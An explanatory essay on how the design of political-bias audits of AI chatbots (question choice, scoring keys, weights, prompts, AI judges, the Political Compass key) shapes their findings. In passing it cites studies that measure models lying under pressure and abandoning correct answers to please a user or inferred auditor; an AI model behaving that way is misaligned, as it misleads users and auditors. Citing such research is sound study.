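# How the auditor's choice of ideological scale shapes findings about AI models' values

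## How an audit turns answers into a value score

An audit of an AI model's values systematically tests, from outside the model, what positions its answers express. The auditor asks a language model (the kind of text-generating program behind a chatbot) a set of questions, records the replies and turns them into a number, which usually represents a place between left and right. People now ask these models to summarise policy debates and answer politically charged questions, so regulators, journalists and AI companies have reasons to want such a number.

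An audit's instrument consists of the questions, the prompt around them, the answer format, the scoring rule, the people or programs that rate the replies, and the formula that calculates the value score. The auditor chooses all of these based on a value map, meaning the auditor's assumptions about which positions belong together, which oppose each other and where the middle lies. Two auditors with different maps can give the same answers different scores.

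### What "a model's values" means

Here, a model's "values" are stable patterns in the positions it expresses, with no claim about inner belief. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take the same approach in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models. They study systematic patterns of response without assuming an underlying psychological state. An audit can check for stability by reversing its statements. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) rewrote each political statement into its opposite. If a model agreed with both versions, they did not count it as leaning either way.

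A model's answers to related questions can be quite consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test or whether a player in a party game was secretly the werewolf. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the replies. For the most capable models, it ranked unseen replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. It was much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether any model really believes anything. Their cases also concerned uncertain facts, so the result doesn't show that a model's political answers are consistent.

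A model's stated positions are also distinct from its conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how they would behave in tests of tendencies such as lying under pressure or dropping a correct answer when a user objects. The predictions barely tracked the measured behaviour (a correlation of +0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves predicted their behaviour just as well. A question about tariffs does not ask a model to predict itself, so this finding does not undermine the audit score as a record of answers. It is a reason to be cautious about using the score to predict how the model will behave when a user wants help with a speech.

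### From question to number

The auditor starts by choosing questions. Faulborn and colleagues took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, two long-running academic surveys. The choice of questions determines which issues can affect the result. If a list has many questions about taxation and none about policing, the result will reflect the model's position on taxation, even if the auditor gives it a broader label.

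The auditor also chooses how to present each statement to the model, and can ask for an opinion, ask for a rating from 1 to 5, or paste in the statement alone. Faulborn and colleagues used ten such prompts and three wordings of every statement, and ran each combination three times on 11 models, producing 88,110 replies. Testing many versions is useful because small changes can alter the results. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, describes an experiment in which changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. The auditor must also choose an answer format. Fixed options make scoring easy, but few people talk to a chatbot that way. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, report that forced choice changes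 models' answers and that researchers disagree about the direction of the change.

If the model replies in free text, someone has to code the replies. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier to sort them into "agree", "disagree", "neutral" and "unrelated". To check it, two of them labelled 264 replies by hand, and they agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then kept only the replies that the classifier sorted with high confidence, which removed about a third of the data. They counted neutral replies, which pulled the score toward zero, and dropped unrelated ones. Another auditor might have dropped the neutral replies as well, which would move the score of a model that often hedges further from the middle. An AI judge, meaning a language model that rates another model's answers, can do the coding faster, but the coding still involves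 judgment. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of the Political Compass in 14 languages, reports that the AI judges it tried did not agree reliably on subjective properties of the replies.

After coding establishes what the model answered, the scoring key specifies which end of the scoring axis each answer counts toward. The scoring axis is the line on which the auditor places the answers. In Faulborn and colleagues' audit, two authors decided whether agreeing with each statement was left or right. Their kappa of 0.77 indicates substantial agreement, but they sometimes put a statement on opposite sides even though they were working on the same project.

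Then the auditor decides how much each answer counts. Weighting all answers equally is also a choice, because topics with more questions then count for more. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside politics. MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average makes law count almost six times as much, though nobody has argued that law is six times better evidence of intelligence. Likewise, if a political audit has five questions on immigration and one on housing, equal weights treat immigration as more important than housing.

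Last, the auditor adds up the answers and compares the total with a neutral point, the position on the axis that counts as unbiased.

### Four answers, several scores

The whole chain fits in one line:

S = (1/n) Σ wᵢ kᵢ rᵢ

n is the number of questions. For question i, rᵢ is the answer (+1 for agree, −1 for disagree), kᵢ is the key's direction for agreement (−1 for left, +1 for right), and wᵢ is the weight. When every weight is 1, S runs from −1 (entirely left) to +1 (entirely right).

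Suppose a model agrees with a higher minimum wage, limits on carbon emissions and lower tariffs, and disagrees with legal cannabis. Scoring keys A and B are identical except that A counts agreement with lower tariffs as right-wing and B counts it as left-wing.

| Statement | Answer (r) | Key A (k) | k × r | Key B (k) | k × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
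| Limit carbon emissions | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lower tariffs | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Legalise cannabis | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Score S** | | | **0** | | **−0.5** |

The same answers place the model exactly in the middle under key A and halfway to the left-hand end under key B. Both keys are defensible. An auditor who sees tariff cuts as free-market policy will choose A, while one thinking of a right-wing government that raises tariffs may choose B.

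The weights can also change the score. If the minimum wage counts double under key A, S becomes −0.25. Even without explicit weights, the formula can give some answers more weight than others. Faulborn and colleagues average the answers to left-wing and right-wing statements separately, subtract the left average from the right one and halve the result. When a questionnaire has as many left-wing as right-wing statements, this gives the same number as S with equal weights. But key A has three left-wing statements and only one right-wing one, so the tariff answer carries as much weight as the other three together. The right average is +1 and the left average is +1/3, which gives a score of +1/3, so the same answers under the same key now look moderately right-wing.

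Averaging the left-leaning and right-leaning statements separately helps keep a habit of agreeing from skewing the score. A model that agreed with all four statements would get −0.5 from the plain formula under key A, because most of the statements lean left, but 0 with separate averages. Established tests can have the same imbalance. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-coded and 20 left-coded statements in the Political Compass, so a habit of agreeing shifts that test's score to the right.

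A score of zero in this example means that left-coded and right-coded answers cancel out across these four questions. It does not measure where voters stand or which answers are correct. Didenko and colleagues instead use the share of answers at one pole, which runs from 0 to 1. Both options in each of their questions are legitimate, so there is no answer key.

### What a score can be evidence of

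Psychologists have long dealt with this sort of problem, and their vocabulary applies here. Economic conservatism is a construct, which means that testers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what people say and do. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. In the founding paper on the idea, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick likewise argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. In the example above, the four answers are decent evidence that the model endorses a higher minimum wage but poor evidence that it is a centrist.

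Two of Cronbach and Meehl's points apply almost directly to the tariff question. They required new data for any rescoring of an old test, just as for a new test, so evidence that supported key A does not automatically support key B. They also saw that people who mean different things by a word cannot rely on the same validation. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it fails. Likewise, auditors who disagree about what "left" includes cannot settle the disagreement by collecting more data on the model.

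Messick names two ways a score can go wrong. The instrument can be too narrow and miss part of what it is meant to measure, as when an "economic" score rests only on questions about tax. It can also pick up something unrelated, such as a habit of agreeing with statements. He thought both happen to some degree in every assessment.

AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to their own tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standardised tests that researchers use to compare language models. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and where they defined what they were measuring, the definition was contested almost half the time. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same thing ranked the models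 more similarly than tests of different things. The accuracy score on a question set called BBQ, a widely reported measure of social bias, failed the check. Its ranking resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests, so it may be measuring reasoning. Social bias is different from political leaning, but an ideological score can also measure something other than what its label says.

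Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score, whether or not the score means what its name suggests. Lin distinguishes three checks of reliability: rerunning the same test, rewording it, and seeing whether answers to questions about one construct correlate. A test can pass all three and still measure nothing of interest. Sühr and colleagues imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where it may well display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

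Comparisons need something more, which psychologists call measurement invariance: the instrument has to work the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues set it out with a simple model of a single answer,

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the construct, λᵢ is how strongly answer i responds to it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Invariance holds if respondents with the same ξ have the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. The groups might be humans and models, or one model in two languages.

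In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), GPT-3.5 moved from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while the newer GPT-5.2 moved the other way, from −5.7 to −7.4. All five models stayed left of the test's centre on this axis in all three languages, but their order often changed. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five swapped order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis, though some of these pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

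Didenko and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. They tested twenty models, eleven of them in Russian as well as English, and the models stayed in the same order even when their scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale. The studies used different questions, languages and models, so they do not directly contradict each other, but it is not safe to assume that either the order of the models or their positions on the scale will stay stable.

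The λᵢ in the equation is called a factor loading. A factor is an unobserved dimension that an analyst infers from answers that vary together. For example, if the models that favour a higher minimum wage also tend to favour carbon limits, one dimension may lie behind both. A principal component is closer to a summary of the answers. It is the weighted sum that captures the most variation among respondents, or the most of what earlier components left over. With either method, the auditor calculates wᵢ and kᵢ from the data instead of choosing them by hand, but still has to name the result. Cronbach and Meehl warned that anyone who regards factors as "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof, but allowed that factors can also be treated as a convenient frame of reference.

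Auditors get their axes in three main ways. Some use a single ideological axis and a key like the one in the example, which counts every answer toward the left or the right. Others take several axes from an existing theory of human values or culture and score each separately. A third group derives axes from statistical patterns in models' answers, in texts or in a model's internal activity, and names them afterwards.

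## Deciding which answers count as left or right

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six chatbots that relied on a left-right scoring key. It found that GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that then ran the main free version of ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. A critic later reran the test on the same model with a different prompt and fewer questions, and got 15.8 percent. Making these changes one at a time gives a rough idea of how much the test's design affected the result.

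### The Washington Post test

According to *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), the Post wanted to know whether popular chatbots give balanced responses on controversial political issues. It took its 30 questions from an earlier Stanford and Dartmouth study of how slanted Americans find chatbots' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that some of that study's questions were ones its respondents said they would ask a chatbot.

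Each model also received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it reads before the question. The Post's prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. It also told the model to avoid the first person, not to mention the prompt and not to give "the essay" a title. Each answer then got one of three labels: only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of left-only answers for each model:

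| Model | Company | Left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

The results for Arya and Grok surprised people because of how the companies market these models. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Musk's public position, but its left-only answers outnumbered its right-only ones. GPT-5.5 gave one right-only answer and Gemini gave none.

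With 30 questions, each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 22 answers, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What the prompt changed

The critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first using the Post's prompt and then removing one more condition each time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
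|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without "fringe" questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the prompt accounts for 46 points of the total drop of about 64, and the choice of questions accounts for 18. For Claude, counting from the rerun, the prompt accounts for 29 points and the questions for 9. The prompt's share is roughly three-quarters in both cases, but it depends on the order of the steps. The critic removed the fringe questions last, when fewer one-sided answers remained. Removing them first might have given the questions a larger share.

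A word limit would matter because 30 words leave little room for a second argument. The effect of the other instructions is harder to explain, because none of them mentions politics. When the critic tested them one by one, the ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level. The critic guesses that the word "essay" was responsible, because essays usually argue for one side. Paraphrases that avoided the word seemed to support this guess, but both comparisons were within the margin of error.

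The critic mainly objects that hardly anyone asks a chatbot for a 30-word answer in ninth-grade English, so the Post measured something users rarely see. That is a good reason not to apply the 80 percent figure to ordinary conversations. The word limit can explain why the answers were one-sided, but not why 24 of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers fell on the left and one on the right. Either the model tends to give the left-leaning argument when it has room for only one, or the questions and the key made the left-coded answer the natural one.

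### Disputed answers in the key

The last step in the table is relevant to the second possibility. It dropped questions without changing any labels. Dropping a question amounts to setting its weight to zero in the scoring formula. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the answer coded as left and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the answer coded as right.

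That left 95 answers per model, which fits 19 questions asked five times each, so the rule probably removed 11 of the 30 questions. If so, the percentages imply that GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to about 65 percent of the removed questions and 16 percent of those kept. For Claude, the figures are about 25 percent and zero. Much of the one-sidedness that remained without the system prompt therefore came from questions where few of one party's voters supported the answer attributed to that party.

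The critic objected to a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The key counted "yes" as the right-wing answer, though most Republicans would say no. An answer with arguments only against conquest is therefore labelled left-only, even though most people in both parties share that view. The critic makes the same complaint about labelling as right-wing the views that Russia is an ally, that labour unions should be banned and that America needs authoritarian government. According to The Decoder, only Gemini's answer included an argument for conquest, which was that it could strengthen the US economy. Under the Post's labels, that made its answer more balanced than the others.

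Whether an answer counts as left or right can also change over time. In the previous section's example, the Post's key treated scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning. But before Donald Trump's presidency, most Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs do harm. A model trained to repeat that evidence would have looked right-leaning then and looks left-leaning now, without having changed. An auditor could reasonably code the question by the parties' current positions, but then the score measures the model's distance from today's parties and isn't comparable with a score from ten years ago.

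Another question asked whether the government should decide which classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many conservatives who want elected officials to have some say over public universities would still deny that they oppose academic freedom. The wording pairs one side with an attractive principle and the other with a government order, so a model can pick the left-coded answer because the principle is appealing. Asking whether state legislatures should have any say in the curriculum of public universities would raise the same dispute without favoring the left-coded answer.

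The critic's rule deals with the conquest question but makes its own assumptions. It defines a real debate by the current opinions of two American parties, and the 30 percent threshold is a judgment call. A position can also pass or fail because a party changed its mind, the same instability that makes the tariff question awkward. And the rule requires only that each side's answer have some support in its own party. A question can pass even if 70 percent of Republicans prefer the "left" answer, which makes it a poor marker of what divides left from right.

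The odd questions do not account for all of the left-leaning answers. GPT-5.5 also gave answers in favor of higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, and against the death penalty. The Decoder notes that a majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades. These are ordinary political disagreements with many people on each side, and the answers count as left-leaning without any unusual coding.

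### Presenting both sides

The "both" label has the same weakness in the Post's analysis and the critic's rerun. A chatbot that mentioned arguments from both sides in every answer would score as perfectly balanced even if it recommended the left-wing policy every time, and few people would call that neutral.

The critic saw this problem and had the remaining 95 answers per model scored again under stricter criteria. One was whether an answer showed any preference between the two sides, even if it covered both. Another was the answer's overall leaning, taking into account its framing, hedges, final recommendation and the quality of the evidence it cited.

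| What counts as left-leaning | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| No substantive treatment of right-leaning arguments | 21.1% | 0% |
| Any preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| Solidly left overall | 10.5% | 0% |

The figure for GPT-5.5 runs from about one in ten to almost three in four, even though every row is based on the same answers to the same questions, with no word limit and no fringe items. Someone could quote the first row to show that the model is balanced, or the third to show the opposite. Several rows read together are more informative than any one alone. They show that GPT-5.5 usually covered both sides and usually favoured the left one, mostly in mild terms, and that Claude did so much less often. GPT-5.5 leaned further left than Claude in every row and in the Post's original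 test, so that finding seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

A stricter criterion can also count too many answers as left or right. If the evidence on a question favours one side, a model that weighs it accurately will show a preference, which the preference criterion will count as a lean. The critic acknowledges a related problem with loaded questions, where an answer that defends academic freedom can register as a left preference even if the rest of it is centrist. The measure of overall leaning was added for this reason.

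Asking for both sides assumes that there are two and that each deserves a hearing. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality can't be fully achieved and isn't always desirable. On the conquest question, for example, some people will think that a chatbot should give the best case for any policy a user asks about, while others will think that a case for seizing another country's resources doesn't deserve equal space. An auditor has to take a view on that to choose between a "both" label and a "left" label.

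### Are honesty and harm avoidance left-wing?

Some authors expect a well-trained model to score as left-leaning. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. AI companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, a process known as alignment. Hagendorff argues that honest and harmless models must lean left, so researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

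The argument about harm starts from research in moral psychology, which finds that liberals put most weight on avoiding harm and on fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity. The AI companies' published guidelines cover harm and fairness but contain nothing about honouring authority or tradition, so a model that follows them will tend to sound liberal. Hagendorff adds that the lean seems to arise in the later stages of training, when companies teach models how to behave, rather than in the earlier stage, when models learn from large amounts of text.

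The argument about honesty is that the accurate answer to some questions has become associated with one political side. Denial of climate change and vaccine effectiveness is more common on the far right, so a model that corrects false claims about them will contradict that side more often. Hagendorff cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training for truthfulness increased models' left-leaning bias. The Decoder raises a similar concern about the Post's questions. It argues that on some of the topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and that asking for a conservative answer would mean treating facts or basic rights as optional.

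Hagendorff also points to correlations between left-wing government and outcomes such as lower inequality, lower military spending and longer life expectancy, and between liberal views and traits such as openness and reflective thinking. These correlations are the weakest part of the case, because they don't show that left-wing policy caused the outcomes, and counting lower military spending as a better outcome takes a side in a political dispute.

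Even the better parts of the argument apply to only some of the questions in an audit. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist and co-author of the study behind the Post's questions, told Harrison that people may agree on the basic facts about the death penalty but disagree about which values matter most. One model in that study, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered that the death penalty should be abolished because doing so "promotes fairness" and shows that life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or possible deterrence, and users saw it as left-leaning. Including those points would not have made it less honest or more harmful.

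The principle of avoiding harm can support either side of a political question, depending on whose harm counts. Supporters of the death penalty think it prevents murders, and opponents think it kills people who should live, so both are trying to prevent harm. If a model trained to avoid harm always takes one side of such a question, that may reflect whose harms its developers had in mind more than the principle itself.

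The link between accuracy and the left also depends partly on timing. The same evidence on tariffs that supported most Republicans' position before Trump now supports a left-coded answer. A questionnaire of factual claims that the left finds uncomfortable would make an accurate model look right-wing. Fulay and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about truthfulness on particular questions under current political conditions, and doesn't establish that truth leans left in general.

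In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, Democrats mostly didn't see the answers as neutral. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted toward Democratic views. If the lean were only a matter of getting the facts right, one would also expect Democrats to find the answers neutral. Perceptions can be mistaken too, and Hall warns that an answer users find neutral may not be correct.

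The word "inevitability" also fits poorly with the differences between models. All the large companies train for honesty and harmlessness in some form, yet the Post's left-only share ranged from 7 percent for Gemini to 80 percent for GPT-5.5. Hagendorff could reply that even a small lean counts, and the critic's stricter scoring did find some preference for the left even in Claude. But if alignment allows differences that large, much of GPT-5.5's score must have some other source. An auditor can investigate this by scoring factual and value-based questions separately. The results would support Hagendorff's explanation if the lean appeared only on factual questions, but not if it persisted on value-based ones such as the death penalty or tax rates.

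### The politics of the people who apply the key

Someone still has to read each answer and decide which label fits. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that trained coders disagree systematically about political texts, and that their disagreements carry over into the positions researchers calculate from them. Vague instructions are part of the reason. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes earlier research in which guidelines with different levels of detail led to significantly different labels, though more detail didn't always help. Another reason is that people with different politics interpret the same text differently.

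How much a labeller's party matters seems to depend on the task. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party significantly affected what they took a comment's subject to be (p < 0.001), but not whether they thought the commenter had taken the vaccine or regretted it. Even for the subject, the practical effect was small. Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.51, the same as the group as a whole.

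On more divisive material, raters' political differences can carry over into models trained on their labels. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of online comments about LGBTQ+ news, raters from different parties disagreed about which comments counted as hopeful speech. The researchers then trained separate language models on each party's labels. The models agreed with one another more than the raters had, but some partisan differences remained, including the exclusion of trans people found in some Republican raters' labels. An auditor who trains a classifier on human labels, as Faulborn and colleagues did, can pass on the raters' politics in the same way.

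Coders' judgments also depend on which party they think made a statement. In a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers attached party names at random. Coders rated the same statement more positively when it seemed to come from the Greens and more negatively when it seemed to come from the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

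Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements to four language models. The models reacted to the party names in the same directions as people did, and they also reacted to the centrist parties. In one analysis, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 46 percentage points, compared with 22 for human coders. In an analysis that ignored differences between the statements, the models' effect was 14 points, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size relative to people's. The models are now old, but the experiment is still a good reason to hide a chatbot's name from any person or program that rates its answers. A rater who knows that an answer came from Grok may read it as more right-wing than the words justify.

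AI judges may also have political leanings. Hagendorff mentions two studies that suggest this. One found a slight left-leaning skew in how GPT-4 classified the politics of news sources, and the other found that language models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested their own judges in *PoliticsBench*. They chose three models from different companies to span the range of political leanings they had seen, and had each score three sample answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, the judges gave the left-leaning answer +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. All three gave the balanced answer nearly the same score, so using several judges did not remove the leftward tilt.

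The tilt may come more from the scoring key than from the judges. Khetan and Khetan score each answer on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The traits come in pairs, such as tradition and progress, and the last pair is moral certainty and nuanced pragmatism. If nuanced pragmatism is the liberal half, as the order of the pairs suggests, balance alone makes an answer score as more liberal.

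Either way, the shift would change how far each chatbot is from the centre. Seven of the eight chatbots tested averaged between about +25 and +39, while Grok averaged −8. If +15.5 is the real centre of the scale, Grok is about 23 points to the right of it, as far as the most left-leaning model is to the left. One sample answer is not enough to recalibrate the scale, but it does cast doubt on the published zero.

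The critic who reran the Post's test also relied on AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which come from the same two companies as the models under test, but the checks on them were fairly thorough. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's own labels on 178 of 180 answers, and the two judges agreed on whether each of the 95 answers in the final step was left-only, right-only or both. They disagreed more about the longer answers written without a word limit, because Claude Fable 5 tended to accept a "both" label if an answer mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. In a blind check of 30 labels, the critic agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol every time.

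High agreement makes careless mistakes unlikely, but judges can agree because they share an assumption. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how people and language models labelled the ideology of news articles. For both, warmth toward Democratic politicians or healthcare moved the label left, and warmth toward Republican politicians moved it right. An AI judge that matches human labels may therefore have picked up the same associations. This matters most for questions like the one about conquest, where the critic disputes the association itself, because two judges who both take "no" to be the left-wing answer will agree even if the critic is right.

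Agreement also tends to fall as the judgment gets subtler. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people rated 100 chatbot replies from extreme left to extreme right. Their average ratings correlated with those of AI judges at 0.63, so the AI scores accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the human ones, though the researchers had deliberately picked the replies on which the AI judges agreed least. Anthropic also found differences between Claude and GPT-5 when it gave them the same rubric for even-handedness. According to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude seemed to give more weight than GPT-5 did to whether the two answers in a pair were equally substantial and well presented.

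AI judges can still be useful. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat different countries in international conflicts, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to judge only models from other companies. A second judge from another company ranked the models consistently with the first, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. These checks make the comparison between models more credible, but a bias shared by both judges could still shift every score in the same direction.

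Sirotkina suggests preserving disagreement among human raters. Researchers usually take the majority label, which suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether a bill passed. For evaluative questions, she argues, a majority label mostly favours whichever group supplied the most raters. Her system, trained on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, predicts how different groups will see an image instead of giving it a single score. An auditor could likewise preserve disagreement over which answers count as left or right. If raters split over whether support for lower tariffs is left-wing or right-wing, a majority vote would make the published score depend on which raters the auditor recruited. Reporting the score under both codings would show readers that the raters disagreed and how much this affected the result.

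## How a fixed test weights its questions

The Washington Post's critic could see which answers counted as left-wing and object to particular ones. Auditors who use the Political Compass Test can't do this because its makers keep the scoring key secret. The online questionnaire has been public since 2001 and appears in many academic audits of language models. In September 2026 a group of researchers recovered the key by submitting random answers to the site. Anyone with the key can work out how the test scores a respondent who has no politics.

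### A popular quiz with a secret key

The test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned" and "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site turns the answers into an economic score, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a social score, from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

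The Political Compass website says the test added a social axis because a single left-right line describes social attitudes badly. Its example is France's National Front, which people call far right even though some of its economic policies have been to the left of the Socialist Party's. The second axis may add less than this example suggests. *Political Factors* (2003), a blog post, reports that when bloggers plotted their results on a shared chart, nearly all the variation ran along one diagonal, from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian. However, bloggers are not a representative sample, and those on the right differed more on the social axis.

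The site publishes little about how it calculates the scores. An encyclopedia article, *The Political Compass*, quotes the site as having a "strict policy" against releasing scoring details.

Auditors have used the test widely despite this secrecy. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given it to a language model, all within about a year of each other. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, so researchers had plenty of results to compare with new ones. The test is also available in many languages, and researchers collected official versions in 14 of them for *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025). The obvious alternatives aren't clearly better. Röttger and colleagues point out that IDRlabs, a website that also offers a quiz matching people to Greek gods, produced the political test used in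 several audits.

### Recovering the weights

If the site simply adds up points, the score on each axis is

C = b + Σ w_q(a_q)

where a_q is the option chosen for statement q, w_q(a_q) is the number of points for that option, and b is a constant. This is the scoring formula from the first section, with the direction and the weight of each answer merged into one number.

To find these numbers, *Navigating the digital spectrum* generated 372 random sets of answers, submitted each to the public site and recorded the two scores. It fitted a linear model to 322 of the sets and used the other 50 to check the model.

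A few hundred sets of answers are enough because there are only 187 unknowns. Four options for each of 62 statements make 248 possible answers, but every respondent picks exactly one option per statement. Adding a point to all four options of a statement and subtracting a point from the constant b would therefore change nobody's score, so only the differences between options matter. That leaves three unknowns per statement, plus the constant. The researchers then simplified the model further, because many weights were zero or followed a regular pattern.

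On the 50 sets not used to fit the model, its predictions were off by about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale. A fit that close would be very unlikely if the site did anything more complicated than adding up points, so the recovered weights can be treated as the site's scoring key.

Eighteen statements count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis and none toward both. The remaining statement, that a real free market requires limits on the ability of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies, counts toward neither. The researchers checked it by hand on the official site, and the scores stayed the same whichever option they chose. The test's makers haven't explained why, but the statement would be hard to code, since a socialist and a free-market economist could both agree with it. An earlier reconstruction, in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, had counted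 17 economic and 45 social statements. Apart from the statement with no weight, the two reconstructions differ on only one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who scored their audit with an older set of weights that auditors had passed around, also count 18 economic statements, 43 social statements and one with no weight.

Moving from one extreme option to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points per statement on average, but the social score by only 0.47. The difference comes from dividing the same 20-point range, from −10 to +10, among 18 economic statements but 43 social ones, not from a decision to treat economic questions as more important. The same is true of the older weights. A typical statement is worth about nine units on either axis before Levy Yeyati and colleagues divide the economic total by 8 and the social total by 19.5.

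The economic score depends heavily on a few answers. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared models' answers in Spanish and English, five statements accounted for 57 percent of the total movement on the economic axis, compared with 38 percent on the social axis. Weights also differ between statements on the same axis. The most heavily weighted economic statement is worth 1.38 points, almost twice as much as the least heavily weighted, which is worth 0.75.

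### Three respondents with no politics

A respondent who answers at random will average (0, 0) over many attempts, but single attempts vary. The variance is 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Roughly one attempt in three will therefore land more than two points from the economic centre, which could easily be mistaken for a moderate left-wing or right-wing position. On the social axis, about one in ten will land that far from the centre. Social scores vary less, again mostly because that axis has more statements. The same 20 points are spread over more answers, so each random choice matters less and more of them cancel out.

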